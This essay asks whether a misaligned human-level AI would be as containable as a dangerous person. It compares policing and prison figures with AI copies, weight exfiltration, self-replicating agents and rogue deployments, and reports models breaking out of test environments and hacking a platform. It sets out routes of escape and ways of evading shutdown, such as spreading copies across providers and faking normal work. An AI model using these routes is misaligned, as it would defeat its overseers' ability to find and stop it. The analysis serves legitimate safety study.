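# Would a misaligned human-level AI be as containable as a dangerous human?

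## The claim that human-level ability means human-level danger

AI containment means limiting the harm an AI system can do if it acts against the wishes of the people who built it or use it. Much of the writing on the subject deals with superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human. A narrower question is how hard it would be to contain AI that is only about as able as a person. Societies already catch or hold back most dangerous people with police, courts, prisons, locks and bank controls. The *parity argument* is that an AI with human-level ability would therefore be a familiar sort of problem, only as hard to contain as a dangerous human.

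The claim rests on a good intuition. Among eight billion people, there must be millions who are both clever and ill-intentioned. Some of them are chemists, bank officials, soldiers or network administrators. They can plan for years, lie well and recruit help, and they have human bodies and passports, which no AI has. Yet almost none of them do damage on a national scale. Adding one AI of the same ability to that population should therefore change very little.

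A commenter in the online discussion *Current ML systems, like LLMs, probably possess primitive agency at best* argued that people deceive and misbehave all the time and we have a pretty good idea how to keep them under control, so an AI that resembles them is no great worry. The commenter added that this holds only while the people in question are not more powerful than the rest of us, as the history of autocracy shows. Security scholars also take the comparison with humans seriously. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), published in the RUSI Journal, a British defence and security journal, draws on the methods that organisations use to guard against their own staff.

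### The premises and the terms

The argument has three premises:

1. A human-level AI can do at most what a capable person can do.
2. Society contains dangerous people well enough.
3. What makes that containment work on people would also work on an AI.

Therefore a misaligned human-level AI is about as containable as a dangerous person.

A *misaligned AI* pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A *human-level AI* can do roughly the range of mental work a capable person can do, though it is better at some tasks and worse at others. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky gave a practical version of this standard, in which the system has no human body but can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do.

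At the end of training, a developer has a file of numbers, the model's *weights*. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. *Compute* is the processing hardware and time needed to train or run it. Each running instance is a *copy*, with its own task and memory. A model becomes an *agent* when someone sets it up not only to answer questions but to take actions with tools over many steps, such as writing and running programs, sending messages, or buying services.

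"Well enough" in premise 2 is a modest standard. Oliver Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, put the worldwide damage from cybercrime and similar attacks at trillions of dollars a year and still called it "largely manageable". A defender of the parity argument can grant that a misaligned AI would do real harm, as criminals do, and need only claim that the harm would stay within limits societies already tolerate.

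### What the argument does not assume

The dispute does not depend on superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024) about models well beyond those of the time but still only approximately human-level. He proposed defining that level with a wargame in which the player tries to manipulate an organisation from within. The game would be hard enough that most unprepared human teams lose, but some well-prepared ones win. Hubinger partly conceded the parity argument, since he expects most of the direct risk of an AI takeover to come from more intelligent models. He worries that things may go wrong at the human-level stage without anyone noticing, because AI systems will by then be doing much of the research meant to keep their successors safe.

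Some well-known warnings concern more capable systems, so they do not count directly against the parity argument. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Even if such a system proved impossible to contain, one at the level of a competent office worker might still be containable.

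An AI also doesn't have to be conscious or hate people to be dangerous. Rod Trent's *Rogue AI isn't rebellion. It's obedience* (2026) compared a harmful agent to a satnav that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible and plots a route through a park. The agent takes the shortest path to its objective that its tools and permissions allow, and that path violates what the user meant. Amodei described stranger possibilities, such as a model that concludes it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players. He rejected the assumption that a dangerous model must relentlessly pursue a single fixed goal.

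The writer Eoin Higgins (2026) argued in *There are no "rogue" AI agents* that AI cannot think for itself or act independently, and that calling it "rogue" lets companies such as OpenAI avoid responsibility. He is right that the company remains responsible, and the definition of misaligned AI doesn't change that. But whether a barrier stops a program depends on what the program does and how persistently it does it, not on whether it thinks for itself.

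### Five tasks of containment

In the parity argument, *containment* has to mean everything that limits the harm a dangerous person or AI can do. It consists of five tasks.

| Task | What it involves | Usual means with a person | Nearest equivalent with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confine | Setting limits on where the person or AI can go and what they can touch | Cells, borders, locked rooms | Closed test environments, restricted accounts |
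| Detect | Noticing harm, or preparation for it | Witnesses, audits, informants | Activity logs, automatic monitors |
| Locate | Finding out where the person or AI is | Addresses, cameras, phone records | Finding every computer that runs a copy |
| Disable | Ending the ability to act | Arrest, physical force | Shutting down copies, deleting weights |
| Deter | Creating the expectation of a cost that outweighs the gain | Fines, prison, disgrace | No settled equivalent |

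Criminologists use the word *incapacitation* for making an offender unable to offend. Prison incapacitates a person, and shutdown or deletion would incapacitate an AI.

AI researchers once used "containment" more narrowly. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) surveyed ways to build a container in which developers could safely test an AI with unknown motives. It was concerned that testing might itself be dangerous, because some AI systems would have an incentive to tamper with the test environment, copy themselves onto the internet or talk their operators into something reckless. Containment in this sense means confinement, which is too narrow for a comparison with people, because society does not confine most dangerous people. It restrains them through the prospect that someone will notice, find and punish them.

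### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

News reports about out-of-control AI agents tend to lump together events in which containment has failed to very different degrees. Sourbut distinguished four such events.

*Breaking in* means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's computer system, which human criminals do every day. *Breaking out* means an agent getting past the limits of the environment the developer has placed it in. Confinement has then failed, but the agent still runs on the developer's machines and the developer can still switch it off. The agent is like a prisoner who gets hold of a phone and runs a fraud from the cell.

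*Full escape* goes much further, with copies of the model running on computers that the developer does not control. A person or an AI must first copy the weights out of the developer's computers, which is called *exfiltration*, and then find enough compute to run them. The result would be a *rogue deployment*, meaning copies that run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for the model. A rogue deployment could also be hidden on the developer's own machines. Sourbut's remaining type is insider infiltration, in which an AI works against an organisation from a position of trust. Sourbut says that breaking in and breaking out have already happened, and that full escape and insider infiltration are still hypothetical but may be close.

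In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Coverage of other incidents that summer was looser. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), an automatically written entry in a public incident monitor, grouped models from four companies as having escaped their test environments. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, from the same month, counted only the Hugging Face hack as a break-out among the incidents reported by then.

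In later cases, OpenAI's agents got into outside databases, and Higgins reasonably complained that the company did not appear to have restricted them from doing so. If so, the agents did not escape confinement, and these cases don't show how well confinement works when somebody tries it.

### Uneven ability

Ability consists of many separate skills, but Premise 1, that a human-level AI can do at most what a capable person can do, treats it as a single quantity. The premise is true only if one copy of the AI is no better than a capable person at any skill. Yet an AI that could stand in for a remote worker at everything must be at least as good as a capable person at every skill. Both conditions hold only if the AI exactly matches the person at every skill. Skills improve at different rates, so by the time the slowest one reaches human level, the faster ones will have passed it.

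Hacking is one of the abilities in which AI has advanced quickly. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander treated it as well known by July 2026 that AI systems hack at least as well as the best humans. According to The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026), AI surpasses humans at cybersecurity tasks, and very few experts in the world can properly understand the breaches.

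Another is training AI models. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on a single graphics processor to post-train small models, which means turning models that have learned from raw text into useful assistants. Clark (2026) reported in August, in issue 468 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, that Intology's system Locus had scored 44.7, compared with best scores of 9.9 in September 2025 and 23.2 in March 2026. With more compute than the test allows, Locus produced models that together beat the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model post-trained by human specialists. The comparison favours Locus somewhat, because the specialists were making a general-purpose product while Locus had a fixed set of tests to aim at. Even so, few capable people could do this work at all, let alone do it better than specialists.

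The same results show that a label such as "human-level" describes a model only loosely. Locus runs on Anthropic's Opus 5, which scored 34.1 without any special set-up. Locus's set-up added more than ten points to the same model's score. People also do better with good tools, but a tester who measures an AI in one set-up can easily underestimate what it will do in another.

A defender of parity could replace the capable person in premise 1 with the best human specialist in each skill. Some elite hackers already work for criminal gangs or hostile governments, and society still functions. This is a reasonable repair, but it depends on elite hackers being scarce. An ordinary hospital or town council gets by with mediocre defences largely because nobody that good attacks it. It would lose that protection if everyone who runs a particular model were running an elite hacker.

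An AI with uneven skills may be easier to contain than a criminal who is competent all round, for as long as its weaknesses last. Most serious crimes take several skills in sequence, and weakness in one can ruin the whole attempt. A burglar who can open any safe but cannot keep quiet gets caught, and an AI that writes brilliant attack code but loses track of its own cover story probably would too. How much this helps depends on which skills are weak. The test environments, activity logs, automatic monitors and shutdown controls used to confine, detect and disable an AI consist largely of software, so an AI whose strongest skill is attacking software is well equipped to defeat them. A comparable lead in legal drafting, for example, would make containment much less difficult.

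### One copy and everything that can run at once

Even if premise 1 held for every skill, it would hold only for a single copy, because "human-level" describes what one copy can do and not what many can do together. Firms full of engineers of ordinary ability routinely build airliners, which no single engineer could build. Amodei pointed out that the resources used to train a powerful model can afterwards run millions of instances of it, which can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. For a merely human-level system, Karnofsky's estimate in Cold Takes was several hundred million copies running for about a year each. Even the wargame that Hubinger proposed as a measure of human-level danger compares the AI's performance with that of human teams.

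This seriously weakens the argument about adding one more clever, ill-intentioned person to the millions already here, which is reassuring only because it assumes a single addition. The total is an upper limit, however, and the actual threat could be much smaller. Copies need compute, which somebody has to pay for, and the developer normally decides how many copies run and on what hardware. Copies of a misaligned model might also fail to work together. A single copy on a rented machine, with no help and no particular advantage in hacking, is about as able as a capable person, so premise 1 is roughly true in that case.

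Ability alone would not determine how hard a human-level AI is to contain, because it doesn't determine this for people. A clerk with a known address and a pension to lose is much easier to stop than an equally clever clerk with a dozen passports and no fear of prison.

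## What containing a dangerous person depends on

Premise 2 of the parity argument, that society contains dangerous people well enough, depends as much on what human beings are like as on what police forces do. Detectives, jailers and border guards rely on facts about people that are easy to overlook because they are so ordinary.

### How the human body helps the police

A person has one body, which can only be in one place at a time. An alibi counts as evidence because somebody who was in Leeds at nine o'clock cannot have fired a gun in London at the same time. This is also why one arrest is usually enough to contain someone. Locking up a burglar stops all of that burglar's break-ins at once, including those the police didn't know about.

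People also leave physical traces. A suspect can change their name, job and country but keeps the same fingerprints and DNA, and much the same face. Joseph DeAngelo, the "Golden State Killer", murdered 13 people in California in the 1970s and 1980s and then stopped. In 2018 investigators compared DNA from the old crime scenes with a public genealogy database, found distant relatives and worked through the family tree to DeAngelo, who was 72 and living in a suburb of Sacramento.

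A fugitive has to eat, sleep and occasionally see a doctor, which takes money and usually help from other people. Officers who have surrounded a house can wait for the supplies inside to run out. Travel is slow enough that police can limit their search to the area the fugitive could have reached since the last sighting. The quickest way out of that area is normally by aeroplane, which means showing a passport.

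Dangerous people are also easier to contain because they age and die. Offending tends to peak in the late teens or early twenties and then decline. A twenty-year sentence takes up a large part of an adult life, and offenders the police can't stop eventually die.

Most ambitious crimes also need accomplices, any of whom may talk or make a mistake, and even a solitary offender usually has parents, a partner or neighbours who notice odd behaviour. Homicide detectives often start with the people the victim knew. In the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), where police recorded the victim's relationship to the offender, about three quarters of homicide victims (7,117 of 9,571) were related to the offender or otherwise knew them. The true share is probably lower, because police are less likely to know the relationship when they haven't found the killer, and strangers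 are harder to find.

### Hobbes and Hart on vulnerability

Political philosophers noticed long ago that government rests on facts like these. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are by nature roughly equal, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He concluded that people without a common power over them live in constant fear of one another. But the same equality makes a common power possible, because a group can overpower any individual.

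Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body, because he believed practical judgement comes from experience, which everybody gains at about the same rate. He made an exception for skills grounded in words, especially science, which he thought few people possess. That exception covers much of what makes a modern criminal dangerous. A chemist or a network administrator can do things that most people could not learn from any amount of ordinary experience.

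Three centuries later the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in *Laws and Morals*, the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), turned this kind of observation into an argument about what any workable legal system must contain. Hart started from the assumption that people want to go on living, and added five facts about them:

- **Vulnerability.** People sometimes attack one another and can usually hurt one another. They therefore need rules that restrict violence.
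- **Approximate equality.** Nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest for long without help, and even the strongest person has to sleep. Everyone therefore has a reason to accept a system of mutual restraint.
- **Limited altruism.** People are neither angels nor devils. Angels would not need rules against harming others, and devils who would destroy at any cost to themselves could not live under them.
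- **Limited resources.** Food, clothing and shelter are scarce and take work to produce, so people need some form of property and, once they divide up the work, some way of making binding promises.
- **Limited understanding and strength of will.** Some people will always put a quick gain ahead of their long-term interest. Society needs sanctions so that those who keep the rules willingly do not lose out to those who don't.

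Hart called these facts truisms, and the rules that follow from them the "minimum content of natural law". The law review article *Opening Hart's Concept of Law* (1986) links them to Hart's phrase "natural necessity". Law has to include such rules only because of what people want and what they are like.

Creatures with a different nature would therefore need different rules. Hart noted that some animals have shells or other structures that make them virtually immune to attack by their own species. If humans became like that, he wrote, the most obvious reason for the rule against killing would vanish. In a 1958 article, he had imagined people with the armour of giant land crabs who could extract their food from the air. Rules against violence and theft would then have little point, and the usual sanctions would have little effect because these people could not be hurt or starved.

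Hart's crabs are all equally safe from each other. A society in which only some members were invulnerable would be much worse off, because the others would still need protection but couldn't enforce it. Hart discussed this possibility under the heading of equality. People who were far stronger than the rest and needed less sleep might gain a lot from aggression and little from compromise. His real-life example was international law, which is hard to enforce partly because some states are so much stronger than others.

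Hart used his five facts to explain what laws must include, and those facts are compatible with either good or terrible policing. Judging how well societies contain dangerous people in practice requires crime figures.

### How often police find the offender

American police are fairly good at finding killers. They cleared 66.5% of murders in 2025, according to crime analyst Jeff Asher's analysis of monthly FBI data in *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century* (2026). Police clear a case by arresting a suspect, or by identifying one they cannot arrest for some outside reason, such as the suspect's death. The FBI put the clearance rate at 47.4% for violent crime as a whole and 17.4% for property crime. After the official release in August 2026, Asher noted that the rates for murder, robbery and burglary were the highest in decades.

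In 2021 and 2022, when the murder rate was much higher than in 2025, police cleared only about half of murders. One of Asher's explanations for the recovery in the clearance rate is that murders fell sharply while the number police solved stayed roughly level. If that is right, detectives can handle only a certain number of cases, and containment gets worse when there are more offences than that.

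Police can contain a repeat offender even if they clear only a small share of crimes. Suppose they clear each property crime with a probability of 17.4%, independently of the others. A burglar then has about a 15% chance (0.826^10) of getting away with ten burglaries. The chance is higher for skilled burglars and lower for careless ones, but it falls with each burglary for all of them, because a mistake on any job can lead police to the same person.

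The odds of being charged are very different for hackers. In the year to March 2025, the authorities in England and Wales recorded 55,576 offences under the Computer Misuse Act, the main British law against hacking and malicious software. According to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* (2025), they passed 2,202 offences to police forces for investigation, and 61 ended in a charge or summons. That is one charge for about every 900 recorded offences. At that rate, a hacker could commit more than 600 offences before the chance of being charged reached one half.

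The ratio is rough because some of the charges relate to offences from earlier years and London's Metropolitan Police had trouble submitting its data. The year before, there were 147 charges and 40,832 offences, or about one charge per 280 offences. The ratio for fraud is similar, with 5,530 charges and more than 1.2 million recorded offences. Newer figures for both are not yet out because the police have been moving to a new reporting system. For comparison, police had charged a suspect in 7.3% of offences such as violence, theft and criminal damage in the year to March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). Even for these more physical crimes, police closed 40.9% of cases without identifying a suspect.

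The Home Office says police resolve so few frauds because offenders often work remotely from other countries, act anonymously online and leave little tangible evidence, such as camera footage. In these cases, police seem to lack facts that would normally help them catch a person. Many offenders also work in gangs, which seems to make fraud harder to investigate.

The FBI received just over a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. There is no matching national total for arrests, but the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) gives a figure for illegal call centres. They generated more than 80,000 complaints, and joint operations with Indian police led to about 175 arrests. Comparing arrests with complaints makes the police look less effective than they are, since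 one gang can have hundreds of victims. In December 2025, for example, Indian police arrested six people whom they accused of defrauding more than 600 Americans.

Police can also limit the damage without catching anybody. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze the money in 3,900 fraud cases, and they held $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, although most of the fraudsters stayed free. This is a useful form of containment, but the amount is small next to losses of $21 billion.

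### How well prisons hold people

People rarely escape once the authorities have physically detained them. Prisons in England and Wales held 87,342 people on 31 March 2026, according to the *Offender Management Statistics Bulletin, England and Wales* (2026). In the preceding year, the prison service, HMPPS (2026), counted 14 escapes. All 14 prisoners escaped from escorts rather than from prisons, and only four were still at large after 30 days. Another 78 prisoners walked out of open prisons, which had no barriers to stop them, and 30 of them were still missing a month later. Staff released 192 prisoners by mistake, more than escaped or walked out.

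Much of this success depends on prisoners' cooperation rather than on walls. Prison governors granted 404,005 temporary releases that year, for purposes such as work and family visits, and in all but 51 cases the prisoner came back. Governors choose people they expect to return, so the figure overstates how reliably prisoners in general would do so. Still, nearly all of these prisoners passed up a chance to run, presumably because running would have put their release date at risk and meant a hard life in hiding.

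Prisons are also much better at confining people than at stopping them from communicating with the outside. HMPPS recorded 11,916 mobile phone finds in the same year. Prison therefore does much more to stop a burglar from committing crimes than to stop a fraudster.

### Kaczynski, bin Laden and Bogachev

The crime figures cover ordinary offenders. Three famous fugitives show what happens when a determined person removes one or more of the usual weaknesses.

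Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, posted or planted 16 bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. He lived alone in a Montana cabin without electricity or running water. He made many of the bomb parts himself from scrap, took great care not to leave fingerprints, and had no accomplices who could give him away. An FBI-led task force that grew to more than 150 people failed to identify him in 17 years of attacks. In 1995, *The Washington Post* published his 35,000-word manifesto. His brother David, whose wife had suspected him first, recognised the ideas and some of the phrasing, and contacted the FBI through a lawyer. Agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996.

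Kaczynski left detectives almost none of the evidence they normally work with, but his family knew how he wrote. He gave detectives his writing himself because he wanted people to read it. A bomber who published nothing and had no brother to recognize his writing might never have been caught. Working alone helped Kaczynski stay hidden, but it also slowed him to 16 bombs in 17 years, about one a year.

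The American government knew Osama bin Laden's name and face before the attacks of September 2001, but it took nearly ten years after them to locate him. For the last several of those years he lived in a walled house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, close to the country's military academy. The house had no telephone or internet connection, the residents burned their own rubbish, and a few loyal men did the shopping and carried his letters. The CIA found the house by tracing one of these couriers, and American commandos killed bin Laden there in May 2011.

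Osama bin Laden had cut off nearly all the signals that give a fugitive away, but he still had a body that needed a house and helpers. Hiding also limited his control over his allies. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy, published some of the letters from the house in 2012. They show a leader frustrated with distant allies whom he could advise but not control. Hiding therefore partly contained him during the ten years when searchers failed to locate him, although he remained free to plan further attacks.

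Containing a dangerous person depends partly on a local government that is willing to act. Police have the Russian hacker Evgeniy Bogachev's name and photograph, and a good idea of where he lives. American prosecutors indicted him over GameOver Zeus, a network of infected computers that stole people's banking passwords, and in 2014 the FBI estimated the losses at more than $100 million. A year later the American government offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest. But Russia does not extradite its own citizens, and American officers cannot make arrests there. Some governments do more than shelter suspects. According to the FBI, North Korea has reportedly sent thousands of people around the world to get remote IT jobs by deception and raise money for its weapons programme.

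In 2014, American and European police took control of Bogachev's GameOver Zeus network and cut the infected computers off from the people running it. Bogachev is also loosely confined, because he has to stay away from any country that might hand him over, but neither the takedown nor this confinement stops him from writing more software.

### Rulers who control the police

Joseph Stalin slept like anyone else, everybody in the country knew his face, and his guards knew where he was. By their own count, his secret police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. Nobody arrested him, because the police worked for him, and he stayed in power until he died of a stroke in 1953.

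Hobbes's point about joining with others applies to tyrants as well as to their opponents. A ruler is physically no stronger than a clerk and depends entirely on other people's obedience. Hart also recognised that a group with enough cooperation can use the law's force to subjugate everybody else. Some tyrants lose power when others stop obeying them. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania fell within days in December 1989 once the army had changed sides. Outsiders can also remove a tyrant, as Vietnamese troops did when they drove Pol Pot from power in Cambodia in 1979, but his government had already caused well over a million deaths.

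### The conditions behind premise 2

Premise 2 describes reasonably well how societies deal with violent people who live near their victims. It fits poorly for offenders who work through a computer from another country, and it doesn't hold at all for those who control the police. This matters for the parity argument because an AI acts remotely by nature. If an AI were just as containable as a human hacker abroad, the argument's conclusion would be true but far less comforting than the figures for murders and prison escapes suggest.

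Remote crime stays within tolerable limits mainly because skilled hackers are scarce, they have to turn what they steal into money, and most of them want to stay alive and enjoy it. Arrests have little to do with it. Containing a dangerous person therefore depends on these conditions as well as on identifying and imprisoning the person.

| Condition | How it helps contain a person | Where it was missing or did not help | What to ask about an AI |
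|---|---|---|---|
| One body in one place | One arrest stops everything the person is doing | Fraudsters with phones in prison | Does stopping one copy stop the others? |
| Lasting physical traces | Police can tie an old crime to a suspect | Kaczynski's bombs | What ties an act to a particular model? |
| Bodily needs and slow travel | Fugitives need supplies and cannot get far quickly | Bin Laden, whose helpers did the shopping | What does it need to keep running, and who supplies it? |
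| Ageing and death | Every criminal career ends | Stalin, who ruled until he died | Does anything end it if nobody acts? |
| Need for accomplices | Other people can refuse, talk or make mistakes | Kaczynski, who had none | Can copies do the work of accomplices? |
| Family and neighbours | Somebody notices and reports it | Anonymous online fraud | Who would notice a change in its behaviour? |
| Something to lose | Punishment is worth avoiding | Hart's devils | Is there any cost it would try to avoid? |
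| Rough equality of strength | A group can overpower any individual | Rulers with an obedient police force | Could it become stronger than the people who guard it? |
| A government able and willing to act | Police can reach the suspect | Bogachev in Russia | Who can shut down a computer in another country? |
| Few capable offenders | Investigators can keep up | Computer misuse in England and Wales | How many copies could offend at the same time? |

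## Copies and speed

Arresting a burglar ends that burglar's crimes, but shutting down one copy of an AI can leave every other copy running. A misaligned AI is harder to stop the more copies there are, the faster new ones start, and the more each one does before anybody responds.

### Two ways to copy an AI

A *weights copy* runs from the model's own file of weights. Developers start these copies all day on their own machines to serve customers. After an exfiltration, someone else could start them on other machines.

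A *rented copy* duplicates an agent's files but not the model's weights. Many agents consist of a few text files, which hold the agent's instructions, personality and memory, and an ordinary program that sends each step of the work to a model on the model owner's computers. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular in early 2026, works this way. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) puts the size of the files that define an OpenClaw agent at about 50 kilobytes. Copying the agent requires renting a server, installing the program, moving the files across and starting the program. In the essay's example, a user tells her agent to copy itself and goes to bed. The agent does this using her account with a hosting company, and when she wakes up there are two agents with the same personality and aims.

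The model's owner can cut off every rented copy of the model by refusing the copies' requests. The hosting company can shut down a copy's server, and payment firms can block payments for it. But an agent can switch to another company's model. When the essay appeared in March 2026, only the most advanced models could keep an agent working for long, so a few companies could together have cut off nearly all such agents.

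Their position weakened in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, called the model excellent and noted that seven companies were already renting it out. An agent that loses access through one company can switch to another, and nobody can recall the weights now that anyone can download them.

An agent may also stay much the same when it moves to a different model. In *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026), a persona running on OpenAI's GPT-4o directed its own transfer to Meta's Llama 3.3, and the original then had a hard time telling the new version from itself. This is fairly weak evidence that the two would behave alike over weeks of work, but it suggests that a rented copy can survive losing access to any one company's model.

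### How long the weights take to move

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers in the file, and Willison gave its download size as 1.56 terabytes. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, the download would take about three and a half hours. The 50 kilobytes that define an OpenClaw agent would take less than a thousandth of a second.

Those hours give a security team time to notice a theft. The team can also limit how much data leaves the data centre. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) pointed out, this limits how much a thief can take, whatever the method of attack. At 10 gigabytes a day, a file the size of Kimi K3 would take 156 days to copy out. The answers sent to customers are text, which compresses far better than weights do, so a company can set a low limit without blocking much legitimate traffic.

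The limit on outgoing data does not restrict copying within the data centre. Machines there routinely exchange weights during training, over much faster connections. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of efficient training for one of the Qwen models, found that about 260 gigabytes could reach another machine in roughly 0.7 seconds, although gathering and loading the weights took longer. Copying would therefore cause almost no delay for a rogue deployment on the developer's own hardware. The limit is also too coarse to stop a few text files from leaving.

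### How many copies could run

The usual way to estimate the number of copies is to assume that the developer runs them on the hardware that trained the model:

copies = training compute ÷ (compute per second for each copy × running time in seconds)

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky based his figure on the assumptions that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, take about 10^30 operations to train, and need about 10^14 operations per second to run. Dividing the training compute by the compute needed per second gives 10^16 seconds of running time. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the training compute could run some 300 million copies for a year each. He compared this with 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

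Developers rarely publish the figures needed to repeat this calculation for their newest models. According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest training run of known size was Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimated the figures for later models from the chips available to train and run them. By these estimates, the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10^27 operations to train and use 1.3 trillion parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word).

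Each parameter requires about two operations per token, and Nesov expected a copy to produce perhaps 60 tokens per second. One copy then needs about 1.6 × 10^14 operations per second, which is close to Karnofsky's guess. But the training compute is nearly 800 times smaller than Karnofsky assumed, so it could run about 260,000 copies for a year rather than 300 million.

Nesov estimates that training takes about three months, so the same hardware could do four times as much work over a full year. It could therefore run about 1.1 million copies at once for as long as the developer used it to run them. The table repeats the calculation for Nesov's projections for later years, assuming 60 tokens per second and three months of training throughout.

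| Model | Operations to train | Operations per second for each copy | Copies for a year from the training compute | Copies at once on the training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, about 2036 | 10^30 | 10^14 | 300 million | 1.3 billion |
| Nesov, 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 260,000 | 1.1 million |
| Nesov, 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^14 | 420,000 | 1.7 million |
| Nesov, 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 9.5 × 10^14 | 670,000 | 2.7 million |
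| Nesov, 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 5.8 × 10^15 | 1.2 million | 4.8 million |

Training compute grows about 170-fold between 2026 and 2031 in these projections, but the number of copies grows less than fivefold, because each copy of a larger model costs more to run. Karnofsky in effect combined the training compute of the 2030s with the running cost of a 2026 model. He could still be right if developers learn to fit human-level ability into a small model. According to its model card, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, about a twelfth of Nesov's figure for the largest models. The hardware that runs 1.1 million copies of one of the largest models could run about 13 million copies of Kimi K3.

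Amodei tied his claim of millions of copies to the computing clusters expected by about 2027. The table gives 1.7 million copies for those clusters, which roughly agrees with his claim, but the real number would probably be lower. Nesov assumed that chips reach 40% of their top speed in training, whereas Epoch AI has assumed 5% to 30% for running models. At 10%, the 2026 figure falls from 1.1 million copies to about 270,000. The calculation also leaves out the compute that agents use for reading.

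Converting copies into an equivalent number of human workers adds far more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimated that GPT-5 was handling about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output equalled the thinking of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of human software work, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the compute by a common estimate of the human brain's compute gives only about 100,000.

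Even the lowest of these figures is more than twice the staff of the FBI, whereas the parity argument assumes a single AI.

### Whether numbers amount to power

Karnofsky argued that the number of AI copies alone would be enough to worry about. If hundreds of millions of highly skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet, we would take the threat seriously, and he thought we should take a similar population of AI copies just as seriously. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the same chips.

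Karnofsky expected two objections. The first is that people could unplug the servers. He replied that a large population of copies would find somewhere safe to run, for instance by recruiting people to rent servers in their own names or by faking the signs of normal work on a company's machines. The second is that rival companies and governments would have AI systems too, creating a balance of power. He replied that this would not help if the systems sided with each other against people.

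The newer estimates weaken this argument considerably. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would rival a large country, but 1.1 million copies would equal about 0.02% of the working-age population and be closer in size to a very large company. A company of that size with criminal aims would still be alarming, but governments have far more people and resources. Karnofsky's reply about the balance of power also assumes that systems from different developers would cooperate, which doesn't follow from how many there are.

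Hardware limits the copies further. Nesov estimates that the largest 2026 models have about 10 trillion total parameters, which take up about 5 terabytes of memory even in a compact format. That fits in one rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which draws around 140 kilowatts. Based on Nesov's chip figures and Epoch AI's range for chip utilization, one rack could run very roughly 200 to 1,400 copies. Anyone hiding several thousand copies would therefore have to hide several racks and their electricity use, and unplugging one rack would stop hundreds of copies at once.

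Karnofsky also considered a world in which people deliberately run few AI systems. Spare hardware would then be plentiful, and a single copy that broke into some servers could multiply quickly. Much of the world's AI hardware is outside the leading developers' control, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concluded that those developers probably use less than half of the total. But other customers are paying for the rest, and a business whose chips suddenly slowed down would have good reason to investigate.

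A large number of copies would matter most in hacking and fraud, where containment of humans is already weakest, because that work divides easily. A thousand copies can look for weaknesses in a thousand different companies, or write to a thousand different fraud victims, with hardly any management. Extra workers are harder to use in other kinds of work. A firm that took on a million employees tomorrow would spend months deciding who should do what. A new drug would still need trials, and a new machine would still need prototypes.

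### Why one arrest is not enough

Suppose n copies run on separate servers and investigators catch each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of catching all of them is p^n. If p is 0.9, investigators have a 90% chance of catching a single copy, but only about a 35% chance of catching all of ten copies (0.9^10) and about a 0.5% chance of catching all of fifty (0.9^50). To have a 90% chance of catching all fifty, they would need to catch each copy with a probability of 99.8%.

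The police get ten chances to catch a person who commits ten burglaries. To contain ten copies of an AI, they would have to catch every one, and each additional copy makes it more likely that they miss at least one.

The calculation depends heavily on whether the copies are independent. If all fifty run at one provider, a single decision can stop them, and the chance of stopping them all stays near 90%. If they are spread evenly across five providers, and investigators have a 90% chance of clearing each one, the chance falls to 0.9^5, or about 59%. The chance depends on how many separate places investigators have to reach, which may be far smaller than the number of copies. A thousand rented copies on a thousand servers all stop if they depend on one company's model with no substitute and that company refuses to serve them.

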